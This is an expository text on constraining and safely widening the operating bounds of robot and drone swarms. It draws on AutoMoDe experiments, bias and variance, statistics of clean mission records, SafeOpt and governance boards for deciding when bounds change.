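What the algorithm learns also depends on how the training record treats an intervention. Suppose the controller plans to fly straight at another drone and a filter makes it brake. If the record pairs the planned action with the harmless result, the algorithm will treat a dangerous plan as a good one. Recording the action the drone actually took, or deducting some reward whenever the filter acts, lets the algorithm learn from the intervention instead. The small quadrotors described earlier learned to imitate a safety filter and then flew without it, which shows that a constraint can provide training data.

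Constraints have had mixed effects on finished controllers. Kim and colleagues' filter kept robots apart far more reliably than barrier conditions alone, but slightly fewer of them reached their goals. The learned controllers of small drones with poor satellite positioning gained from a more cautious estimate of where other aircraft might be, but not from having their actions overridden. These results show how constraints affect controllers in operation, but not whether the controllers would have learned faster or slower under them. To measure that, researchers need to train the same algorithm with and without the constraint for the same number of steps, then compare reward, violations during training and violations afterwards, ideally in conditions that the training did not include.

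A constrained swarm may look better where it trained and worse elsewhere, so the choice of test conditions could decide the result. In the collection that Hamann and colleagues introduce, Edmund Hunt recommends training swarms in varied simulated environments, because designers can hardly foresee every situation a swarm will meet. A bound that keeps all the training in one kind of field limits that variety.

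### Restricted programs that worked better on real robots

The main evidence against a simple trade-off comes from laboratory swarms whose designers restricted the programs the robots could run. AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design, is a family of methods in which a computer assembles a robot's program from ready-made parts. The parts in an early version, Vanilla, are six behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. A program can have at most four states, each running one behaviour, with at most four transitions out of each state. A rival method, EvoStick, evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds.

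*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods with human experts on five tasks, among them gathering in a shelter and covering an area while avoiding forbidden patches. Five researchers who had not worked on AutoMoDe each proposed a task. Each then had four hours to program a colleague's task without restrictions, and four hours the next day to program another task using only Vanilla's twelve parts. They could test their programs in a simulator but could not adjust them after seeing them on real robots. The programs then ran on 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, ten times for each method and task.

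On the real robots, the experts restricted to the twelve parts did best across the five tasks combined. Vanilla came next, ahead of EvoStick and the unrestricted experts. The unrestricted experts' programs had scored well in simulation but did not do as well on the real robots. Francesca and colleagues had expected the restriction to hold the experts back.

All five experts worked without restrictions first and with them the next day, so practice may account for some of their improvement, though not for Vanilla's advantage over EvoStick. That advantage did not hold on every task. EvoStick did better than Vanilla when the robots had to cover as much ground as possible while staying connected. The restricted experts did well on that task with the same twelve parts, so the parts were adequate and Vanilla had searched their combinations badly. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues,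 2015) kept the parts and improved the search. The new version, Chocolate, outperformed Vanilla and both the restricted and unrestricted human designers.

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested whether three methods of evolving neural networks that are more advanced than EvoStick would beat Chocolate, again with 20 e-pucks and five tasks. In simulation, the networks generally did about as well as Chocolate's programs, and in some cases better. Every method performed worse on real robots, but the networks' performance fell far more than that of Chocolate's programs. There, all the networks did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than robots that wandered at random. The advanced methods had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in simulation or on real robots.

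The wandering robots also served as a control. They performed about equally well in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably faithful and that the networks lost performance largely because the design process had fitted them to it.

#### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain this kind of result by splitting a method's average squared error into two parts, leaving aside pure noise:

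average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent gap between what the method produces on average and the ideal. Variance is how much the result changes with accidental details of the data or, in this case, the simulator. Restricting a method usually increases bias, because the ideal program may not be among those allowed, and reduces variance, because fewer programs are available to fit those details.

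In an invented example, the ideal program scores 100 on real robots. A restricted method averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, so its average squared error is 20² + 5² = 425. An unrestricted method averages 95 with a standard deviation of 30, so its average squared error is 5² + 30² = 925. The unrestricted method scores higher on average and can produce the best program, but it is much more likely to produce a very bad one. In the experiments, the networks also scored lower on average, because what the design process had learned about the simulator was wrong in the same direction for all of them.

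Hasselmann and colleagues identify a likely accident of this kind. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, but real robots got stuck, so they tended to cluster against the walls. A network could evolve to depend on sliding without anyone noticing. Every behaviour in Vanilla except stopping already includes obstacle avoidance, which leaves less opportunity for this mistake.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to bounds, because AutoMoDe restricts the programs that designers may choose but leaves the robots' sensors, motors and arena unchanged. A bound on the mission or on capabilities limits what the robots can encounter or do, so it may remove experience without reducing variance. The experiments also measured task performance, not injuries or near misses. They do show that a swarm designed with more freedom can perform worse than one designed under restrictions,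 provided that someone who understands the robots chose the restrictions, since twelve badly chosen parts would have given high bias with little benefit.

### An untested proposal for the right amount of constraint

If some restriction helps and too much harms, there may be a best amount. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, propose a way to find it. In their opening example, drones under very strict geofencing and obstacle-avoidance constraints meet a fallen tree. They all dodge in unison, begin to oscillate and fail to cover the area. With the constraints about 40% weaker, the swarm scatters briefly and recovers within three seconds. Li and colleagues describe this as an illustrative narrative, so the 40% is not a measurement or a basis for deciding how far to loosen a real bound.

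Their hypothesis is that tightening a weak constraint improves control, repeatability and adaptability together, but that beyond some point further tightening reduces adaptability and brings ever smaller gains in the other two. They also suppose that there is a minimum constraint that achieves the required control, and that designers should stay close to it. With λ for the strength of the constraint, they model the three quantities as

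control = 1 − e^(−αλ)
repeatability = 1 − e^(−βλ)
adaptability = e^(−γλ)

where control is the probability that the swarm keeps to its intended behaviour throughout a run, and α, β and γ are rates that someone would have to measure. The model does not fully match the hypothesis. Its adaptability is highest with no constraint and falls from there, so the region in which all three improve together is missing.

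Li and colleagues choose λ by raising each of the three quantities to a power that reflects how much the designer values it, then finding the λ that gives the highest product. They call a design infeasible if the required control needs a stronger constraint than this λ. Suppose α and β are 5, γ is 1 and the designer values all three quantities equally. The product peaks at λ = 0.48, where control is 91% and adaptability 62%. Requiring 95% control takes λ = 0.60, which makes the design infeasible, although adaptability there is still 55%. Many safety engineers would accept that loss of adaptability for the extra control. If the designer gives adaptability a weight of only a tenth, the peak moves to about 98% control and the same design becomes feasible. Feasibility therefore depends partly on the designer's preferences, which Li and colleagues acknowledge by proposing to report how far the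 peak moves with the weights.

They also ran a small simulated pilot, which they present only as a check that their procedure works. In an area-coverage task with 30 agents, control stayed between 94.4% and 94.7% at every strength of constraint, because the task was too easy for the constraint to matter. In a foraging task with 40 agents, control and repeatability seemed to fall near λ = 0.36, although both rise throughout in the model. The statistical power was only 0.2 to 0.3, so a pilot this size would usually miss a real effect, and the dip is not evidence against the model either. The best amount of constraint remains a hypothesis until someone runs the full experiment they plan, which would use three tasks, 20 strengths of constraint and at least 1,000 runs at each.

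### When the trade-off is real, absent or reversed

A bound forces a trade-off between containing risk and learning when the swarm will later meet the condition that the bound excludes, the designers could tolerate the swarm's errors, and they have no easier way to learn the same thing. If any of these conditions fails, there is no trade-off. A bound improves learning when it produces more usable experience than it removes, or when it keeps designers from fitting the swarm to quirks of their simulator. The search mission has examples of all three cases.

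| Bound | Circumstances | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| No flights in gusts of 8 metres per second or more | The team plans winter searches in the hills with a larger swarm | Real: the first bad gust will come when a failure costs more |
| No flights over farmyards | The team will never search near buildings | Absent: the swarm has no use for the missing experience |
| One drone model with the same software and settings | The team compares flights to find faults | Reversed: differences between flights are easier to trace to wind, terrain or numbers |
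| Top speed of 8 metres per second instead of 15 | Slower drones survive more of their crashes | Possibly reversed: more flights per drone, but none at the higher speed |

The team can place a bound in this table only if it knows how people will use the swarm later, and those uses change over time. If a child goes missing in a farmyard next year, the coordinator will want to send the drones there, but the team will have no earlier flights near buildings to learn from.

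## Learning inside the bounds and deciding when to widen them

The team could get some of that experience before a child goes missing, for instance by flying the drones around a farmyard when nobody is there. Makers can learn much of what they can't observe under a bound by testing where mistakes do little harm, while the deployed swarm stays as restricted as before. The results may then justify a wider bound, provided the makers decided beforehand how much evidence they would need.

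### Learning while the bounds stay in place

Testers can try dangerous conditions in a simulator without losing drones. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios. They show which combinations of wind, spacing and speed look dangerous, but only as far as the model is right, and the simulator for the flights near Bordeaux put the threshold in the wrong place. To catch such errors, the guidebook advises testers to alternate between fast simulations and slower, more realistic tests. They run large batches of simulations, then repeat the most informative conditions in the realistic tests. Conditions in which the system will obviously fail or easily succeed add little. If the simulated and realistic results disagree, testers correct the model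 and run the batch again.

A separate test range has real wind, radios and motors, and no bystanders. The search team could fly thirty drones at a fence there in a gale. But a range lacks the disorder of a real search, where, for example, volunteers bunch together, wave at the drones and attract them. Testers can feed simulated people into the software of real drones, but they will behave only as somebody imagined they would.

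Trying new rules on three of the thirty drones limits how many can go wrong. The trial can expose a fault in a single drone, but it is weak evidence of how the swarm will behave when every drone follows the new rules. If the new rules make drones hang back, the other 27 may close the gaps around the three in the trial, but if all thirty hang back, they might drift apart until they lose contact. Results from a mixed swarm are also hard to interpret. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* that an agent can get a different result even when its own settings and its neighbours' are unchanged, because agents it cannot hear from have changed theirs.

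A team can also run a new controller without letting it act, which engineers often call shadow mode. Each drone flies by the old rules while its computer records what the drone would have done under the new ones. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) compare this approach to training junior doctors. The system enters service with its least risky skill, under supervision, and records what it would have done with the riskier ones.

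Shadow mode reveals disagreements between the two controllers in real conditions, but not what would have followed from them. Suppose the new controller would choose differently in 2% of decisions, independently for each drone. The chance that at least one of thirty drones would have acted differently at the very first step is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If the new rules would have moved a drone differently, its neighbours would have reacted to that different position, and from then on the recording no longer matches the flight those rules would have produced. Shadow mode is therefore much better at testing single judgements, such as whether a warm shape in a ditch is a person or a sheep, than at testing group behaviour.

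Ordinary missions also produce near misses. Winfield and colleagues propose logging each robot's battery, sensor readings and movements, the arrangement of the whole swarm, and every intervention by the operators. They point to strong evidence that investigating near misses has made aviation safer. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than accidents. If one near miss in 100 ends in a collision, 30 near misses in 300 missions suggest about one collision per 1,000 missions, a rate too low to measure by counting collisions in 300 missions. The estimate is only as good as the one-in-100 figure, which the team has to get from another source. The team also can't use near misses to learn about conditions that the bounds exclude.

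### A swarm that evolved its own controllers

Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019), in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, ran the simulator on the robots themselves. Nine small wheeled robots in an arena of 2 by 1.5 metres had to push a blue frisbee towards one wall. Each robot kept a population of 256 candidate controllers, tested them in 60-second simulations of the whole swarm, and bred new candidates from the best. The robots also exchanged good candidates by radio. Every two minutes, each robot switched to the best controller it had found.

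Over 20 runs of 16 minutes each, the swarm carried out 3.9 million simulations, covering more than seven years of simulated time in under five and a half hours. The score was the frisbee's average speed in the right direction, as a fraction of a robot's top speed. At the end of the runs, the score averaged 0.21 in simulation, but the real swarm averaged only 0.085 in its last two minutes.

Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between simulation and reality in only two runs and attribute the other differences to sampling error. But the real score was lower than the simulated one in 19 of the 20 runs, which would be very unlikely if sampling error were the only cause, and in four runs the frisbee was moving the wrong way on average. They had already taken steps to reduce the reality gap by matching the simulator to measured pushes and adding ten times the robots'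 measured motion noise.

The controllers were behaviour trees, which are branching sets of checks and actions that a person can read. One of the best had 134 nodes, and software reduced it to nine without changing what it did. The researchers could then work out why it succeeded. A single robot could not push the frisbee steadily, but two could, because their interactions kept correcting its course. The researchers raised the tree's simulated score from 0.27 to 0.30 by adjusting four numbers in it by hand.

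A reviewer could check a nine-node tree before a swarm used it, but in the experiment the robots loaded each new controller automatically and people analysed the tree afterwards. Requiring approval first would lengthen the two-minute cycle to hours or days. A fixed collision-avoidance routine took priority over every evolved controller, so evolution could not remove it. This is a useful way to let a swarm learn inside a bound, although the routine ran on the same robot as the evolved controller and was not an independent monitor. The robots also relied on a motion-tracking system in the room for their headings and their neighbours' positions. Outdoors, a swarm like this could prepare for gusts only if its simulator included them.

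### Changing one bound at a time

Suppose the search team has capped its drones at 8 metres per second and wants to raise the cap to 10. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one bound and decide how far to move it.
2. Write down what counts as a failure, how many clean missions will be enough, and what result will end the trial.
3. Test the new value where a failure costs little, and keep the old bound in force everywhere else.
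4. If the results meet the written standard, widen the bound to the tested value and no further. Otherwise, keep the old one.
5. Watch the deployed swarm closely for a fixed period before changing anything else.

If the drones began to crowd after the team raised both their speed and their number, the team would not know which change to reverse. But some bounds have to change together. At 10 metres per second, with a one-second delay, a drone needs 20 metres to stop instead of 14.4, so the geofence buffer has to grow with the speed cap. The energy of a level impact also rises, from 64 joules to 100, so the team has to reconsider whether the people below are still safe enough.

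Two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A swarm of forty drones may fly safely at 8 metres per second, and a swarm of thirty at 10, but forty drones at 10 could collide. To find such combinations, it makes sense to vary several conditions at once on the test range. The Department of Defense recommends statistically designed experiments, which get more information from each test. The bounds on the deployed swarm can still be changed one at a time.

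Writing the standard down first stops a team from explaining away bad results. If the standard requires 60 clean missions in a row, a swarm with a true failure rate of 5% per mission has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team blames each failure on a bad battery or a freak gust and restarts the count, the chance of passing within ten attempts rises to about 38%.

### How much a clean record proves

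If each mission has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of n clean missions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean missions | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at six missions a day |
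|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 16 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Nearly 14 years |

Three hundred missions without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. That may be enough if a failure means a drone stuck in a hedge, but if it means a volunteer's death, someone would die every 17 days at a rate of 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 470 missions in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

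Few teams can fly enough missions to rule out rare disasters this way, so they also need protection that does not depend on a clean record, such as flying over empty ground. In the Department of Defense's view, if a system has a validated runtime monitor, the rest of it can be certified on weaker evidence.

The missions have to be independent of each other and similar to future ones. Ten missions with thirty drones each include 300 drone flights but only ten trials of group behavior. If all ten are clean, the upper limit is still 26%.

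#### From 30 drones to 300

A clean record with 30 drones may not hold for 300, even if every drone is identical. Suppose the 30-drone swarm fails on 1% of missions, which is about the highest rate consistent with 300 clean missions. If the risk grows with the number of drones, a 300-drone swarm would fail on about 10% of missions. If it grows with the number of pairs that could collide, which rises from 435 to 44,850, the larger swarm would fail on about 65%. The record with 30 drones cannot show which assumption is right, and both could be wrong if swarms behave differently above a certain size.

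Trends can also change within much smaller groups. When Jones and colleagues simulated their nine-node controller in swarms of up to 16 robots, performance rose faster than swarm size up to seven robots, then levelled off. Extrapolating from the early trend would have greatly overestimated the performance of 16 robots. Going from 30 drones to 300 therefore takes several steps, each with its own clean missions.

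#### When the rules change

Updating the swarm's rules partly resets the count. The earlier missions are still evidence about whatever the update left alone, such as the motors, the geofence and the operators' reactions, but they are weaker evidence about how the group will behave. A simple way to allow for this is to give old missions a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective missions = w × old missions + new missions

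With w = 0.2, 300 old missions count as 60. The upper limit rises from 1% to 5%, and the team needs 240 new clean missions to bring it back to 1%. The weight is a matter of judgement, so someone with no stake in releasing the update should choose it before the swarm flies under the new rules.

A swarm that keeps learning in service may never build a useful record. If it changes its rules every 20 missions and earlier missions no longer count as evidence, the upper limit never falls below about 14%. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This might help the vehicle among branches but hinder it on other brown ground. A learning system can also forget how to handle rare but important situations.

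### SafeOpt

An algorithm called SafeOpt automates careful widening for numerical settings such as speed. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, start from at least one setting known to be safe, a threshold h below which performance must not fall, and a limit L on how fast performance can change as the setting changes. After each experiment, the algorithm updates a statistical model of performance and calculates l(x), a value that the true performance at setting x very probably exceeds. It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe region if, for some x already in the region,

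l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

For the search drones, performance is the smallest gap between any two drones during a mission, which must be at least 5 metres. At 8 metres per second, the drones very probably stay at least 9 metres apart. The team assumes that each extra metre per second reduces the gap by at most 2 metres, so speeds up to 10 metres per second qualify (9 − 2 × 2 = 5). If flights at 10 metres per second show that the gap is very probably at least 7 metres, the region extends to 11 metres per second. The team repeats this until no further speed qualifies.

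The algorithm considers two groups of settings within the region, those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the region if tested. It next tests the most uncertain setting in either group. If its assumptions hold, it very probably never tries an unsafe setting and finds a setting nearly as good as the best it can reach safely.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version to tune two settings that control how a real drone corrects its position. They allowed 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. In 30 experiments the algorithm found a much smoother, faster response and never tried a combination that performed below the safety threshold, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have begun with an unstable one. They had to set the threshold below the initial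 controller's performance, because a team that allows no possible loss of performance can't classify any nearby setting as safe and so can't explore.

#### What SafeOpt assumes

The guarantee depends on the statistical limits being right. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven limits with rules of thumb, which forfeits the guarantee. The proven limits require an upper bound on a mathematical measure of how irregular the performance function is, and engineers cannot currently derive that bound from what they know about a machine. In numerical experiments, bounds that were too low led to safety violations. But if engineers choose a very high bound to be safe, the algorithm can end up "getting stuck", according to the longer paper behind this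 work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on L and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can more often estimate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the measure of irregularity while the algorithm runs, and proves safety under its own assumptions.

For swarms, L may be the harder number to get right, because group behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold. If the smallest gap between drones shrinks by 6 metres as speed rises from 10 to 10.5 metres per second, L has to be at least 12. A team that assumed 2 could approve a dangerous speed. With L at 12, the first step from 8 metres per second would be 0.33 metres per second instead of 2, so the team would need many more flights.

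#### Safe settings on the far side of danger

SafeOpt can miss better settings if unsafe ones separate them from the starting point. In the flights near Bordeaux, an unstable region between alignment gains of about 0.1 and 0.2 separated loose milling from orderly flight. If a team counted that instability as unsafe and started at a gain of 0.05, SafeOpt would stop short of 0.1 and never find the orderly flight above about 0.2.

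In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) get round this by interrupting experiments. Their algorithm first learns which states a backup controller can recover the machine from. It then tries settings that may be unsafe and switches to the backup before the machine leaves those recoverable states. They tested it on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The switch works like runtime assurance, and the method is only as safe as the backup. With thirty drones, the backup has to protect the whole group, since stopping one drone may put it in another's path. The search team could instead start again at a gain of 0.3 over an empty test range, where a bad starting point would do little harm.

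SafeOpt was designed for a single decision-maker, but each member of a swarm may know only its own settings and its neighbours'. Tokmak and colleagues adapt it by having each agent treat distant agents' changes as drift over time and predict that drift one step ahead. They tested this only in simulation, including on a line of vehicles following one another. A simpler option for the search team is to give all thirty drones the same two settings and tune them centrally during tests, which leaves two numbers to explore instead of sixty.

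### How testers and overseers widen bounds

Test crews for new aircraft follow a similar procedure called envelope expansion. The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which the aircraft may fly. Crews start well inside it and move outwards in small steps, comparing measurements with predictions before each step. This works well because aerodynamics lets engineers predict the next point from the last. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning components may have no comparable physical model, and that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions.

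Its guidebook applies the same gradual approach to autonomous systems, with more attention to what they can decide for themselves. Testers begin with single components, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its images, then test whole machines and then teams. They can fly the software on cheap stand-in aircraft, then on the X-62A, a modified F-16, before installing it on the intended machine. They can certify a system for a few tasks and add others as it improves. The department acknowledges that testing parts together may not reveal every emergent behaviour. Porter and colleagues recommend regular joint exercises between different autonomous systems and people, because simulation alone is not enough.

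The guidebook also suggests plotting failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time to forecast when a system will be good enough. Most such forecasts don't account for changes in the environment, so improvement over farmland is weak evidence of how the system will perform over mountains. Testing continues after the system enters service because many of the most serious failures are very rare. The department does not claim that these methods guarantee success, and the methods cover only military systems.

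Winfield and colleagues pay more attention to who has authority over the swarm. Their governance board could order changes to the swarm's operation. Its members would include representatives of the people affected, the leader of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who would chair it. During a probationary period, the board would monitor the swarm closely through a dashboard with access to the detailed logs. Once unexpected behaviour had become rare enough, the board would end probation and oversee the swarm less closely. After a serious accident, it would appoint an independent team to investigate. The swarm could return to service only after the operators had carried out the team's recommendations, and the board would then resume close oversight.

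The proposal does not specify how rare unexpected behaviour must become before the probation can end. The board could set a threshold before the probation begins, using the 3/n rule and the defence guidebook's plots of failures over time. It would also have to define unexpected behaviour. Otherwise, the operators could end the probation early because they had got used to what the swarm does and no longer counted it as unexpected.

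### Who should decide, and what should tighten a bound

The operating team knows the swarm best, but it also benefits from wider bounds. It can propose a change and run the tests, while someone outside the team checks the data against the written standard. The board then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to that risk are represented in the vote. In the search, those people are the farm residents and the volunteers. A board can't waive legal limits, so some changes will also need the aviation regulator's approval.

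Tightening a bound has to be quicker than widening one. Any operator should be able to restore the previous bound at once, without first proving that the wider one is dangerous. Agreed triggers for tightening help, because people under pressure to keep flying may otherwise wait for more evidence.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone is hurt, or a drone leaves the permitted area | Ground the swarm and start an independent investigation |
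| Near misses or interventions by the monitor exceed the agreed number | Return to the previous bound and look for the cause |
| Conditions move outside those tested | End the mission |
| The rules, sensors or drone model change | Return to probation and recalculate the effective number of missions |
| Someone proposes a new use | Treat it as a widening, with its own tests |

The agreed number should allow for chance. If the swarm averages three near misses per 30 missions, it will have eight or more in about 1% of 30-mission periods and four or more in about a third, even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. A limit of eight would therefore cause far fewer false alarms than a limit of four. A sudden fall in near misses also needs checking, because a sensor may have failed or operators may have stopped reporting them.

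If one operator can tighten a bound but only a board can widen it, the bounds may become tighter over the years. To counter this, the board could review every emergency tightening within, say, two weeks, and either lift the restriction or state which test results would allow it to do so.
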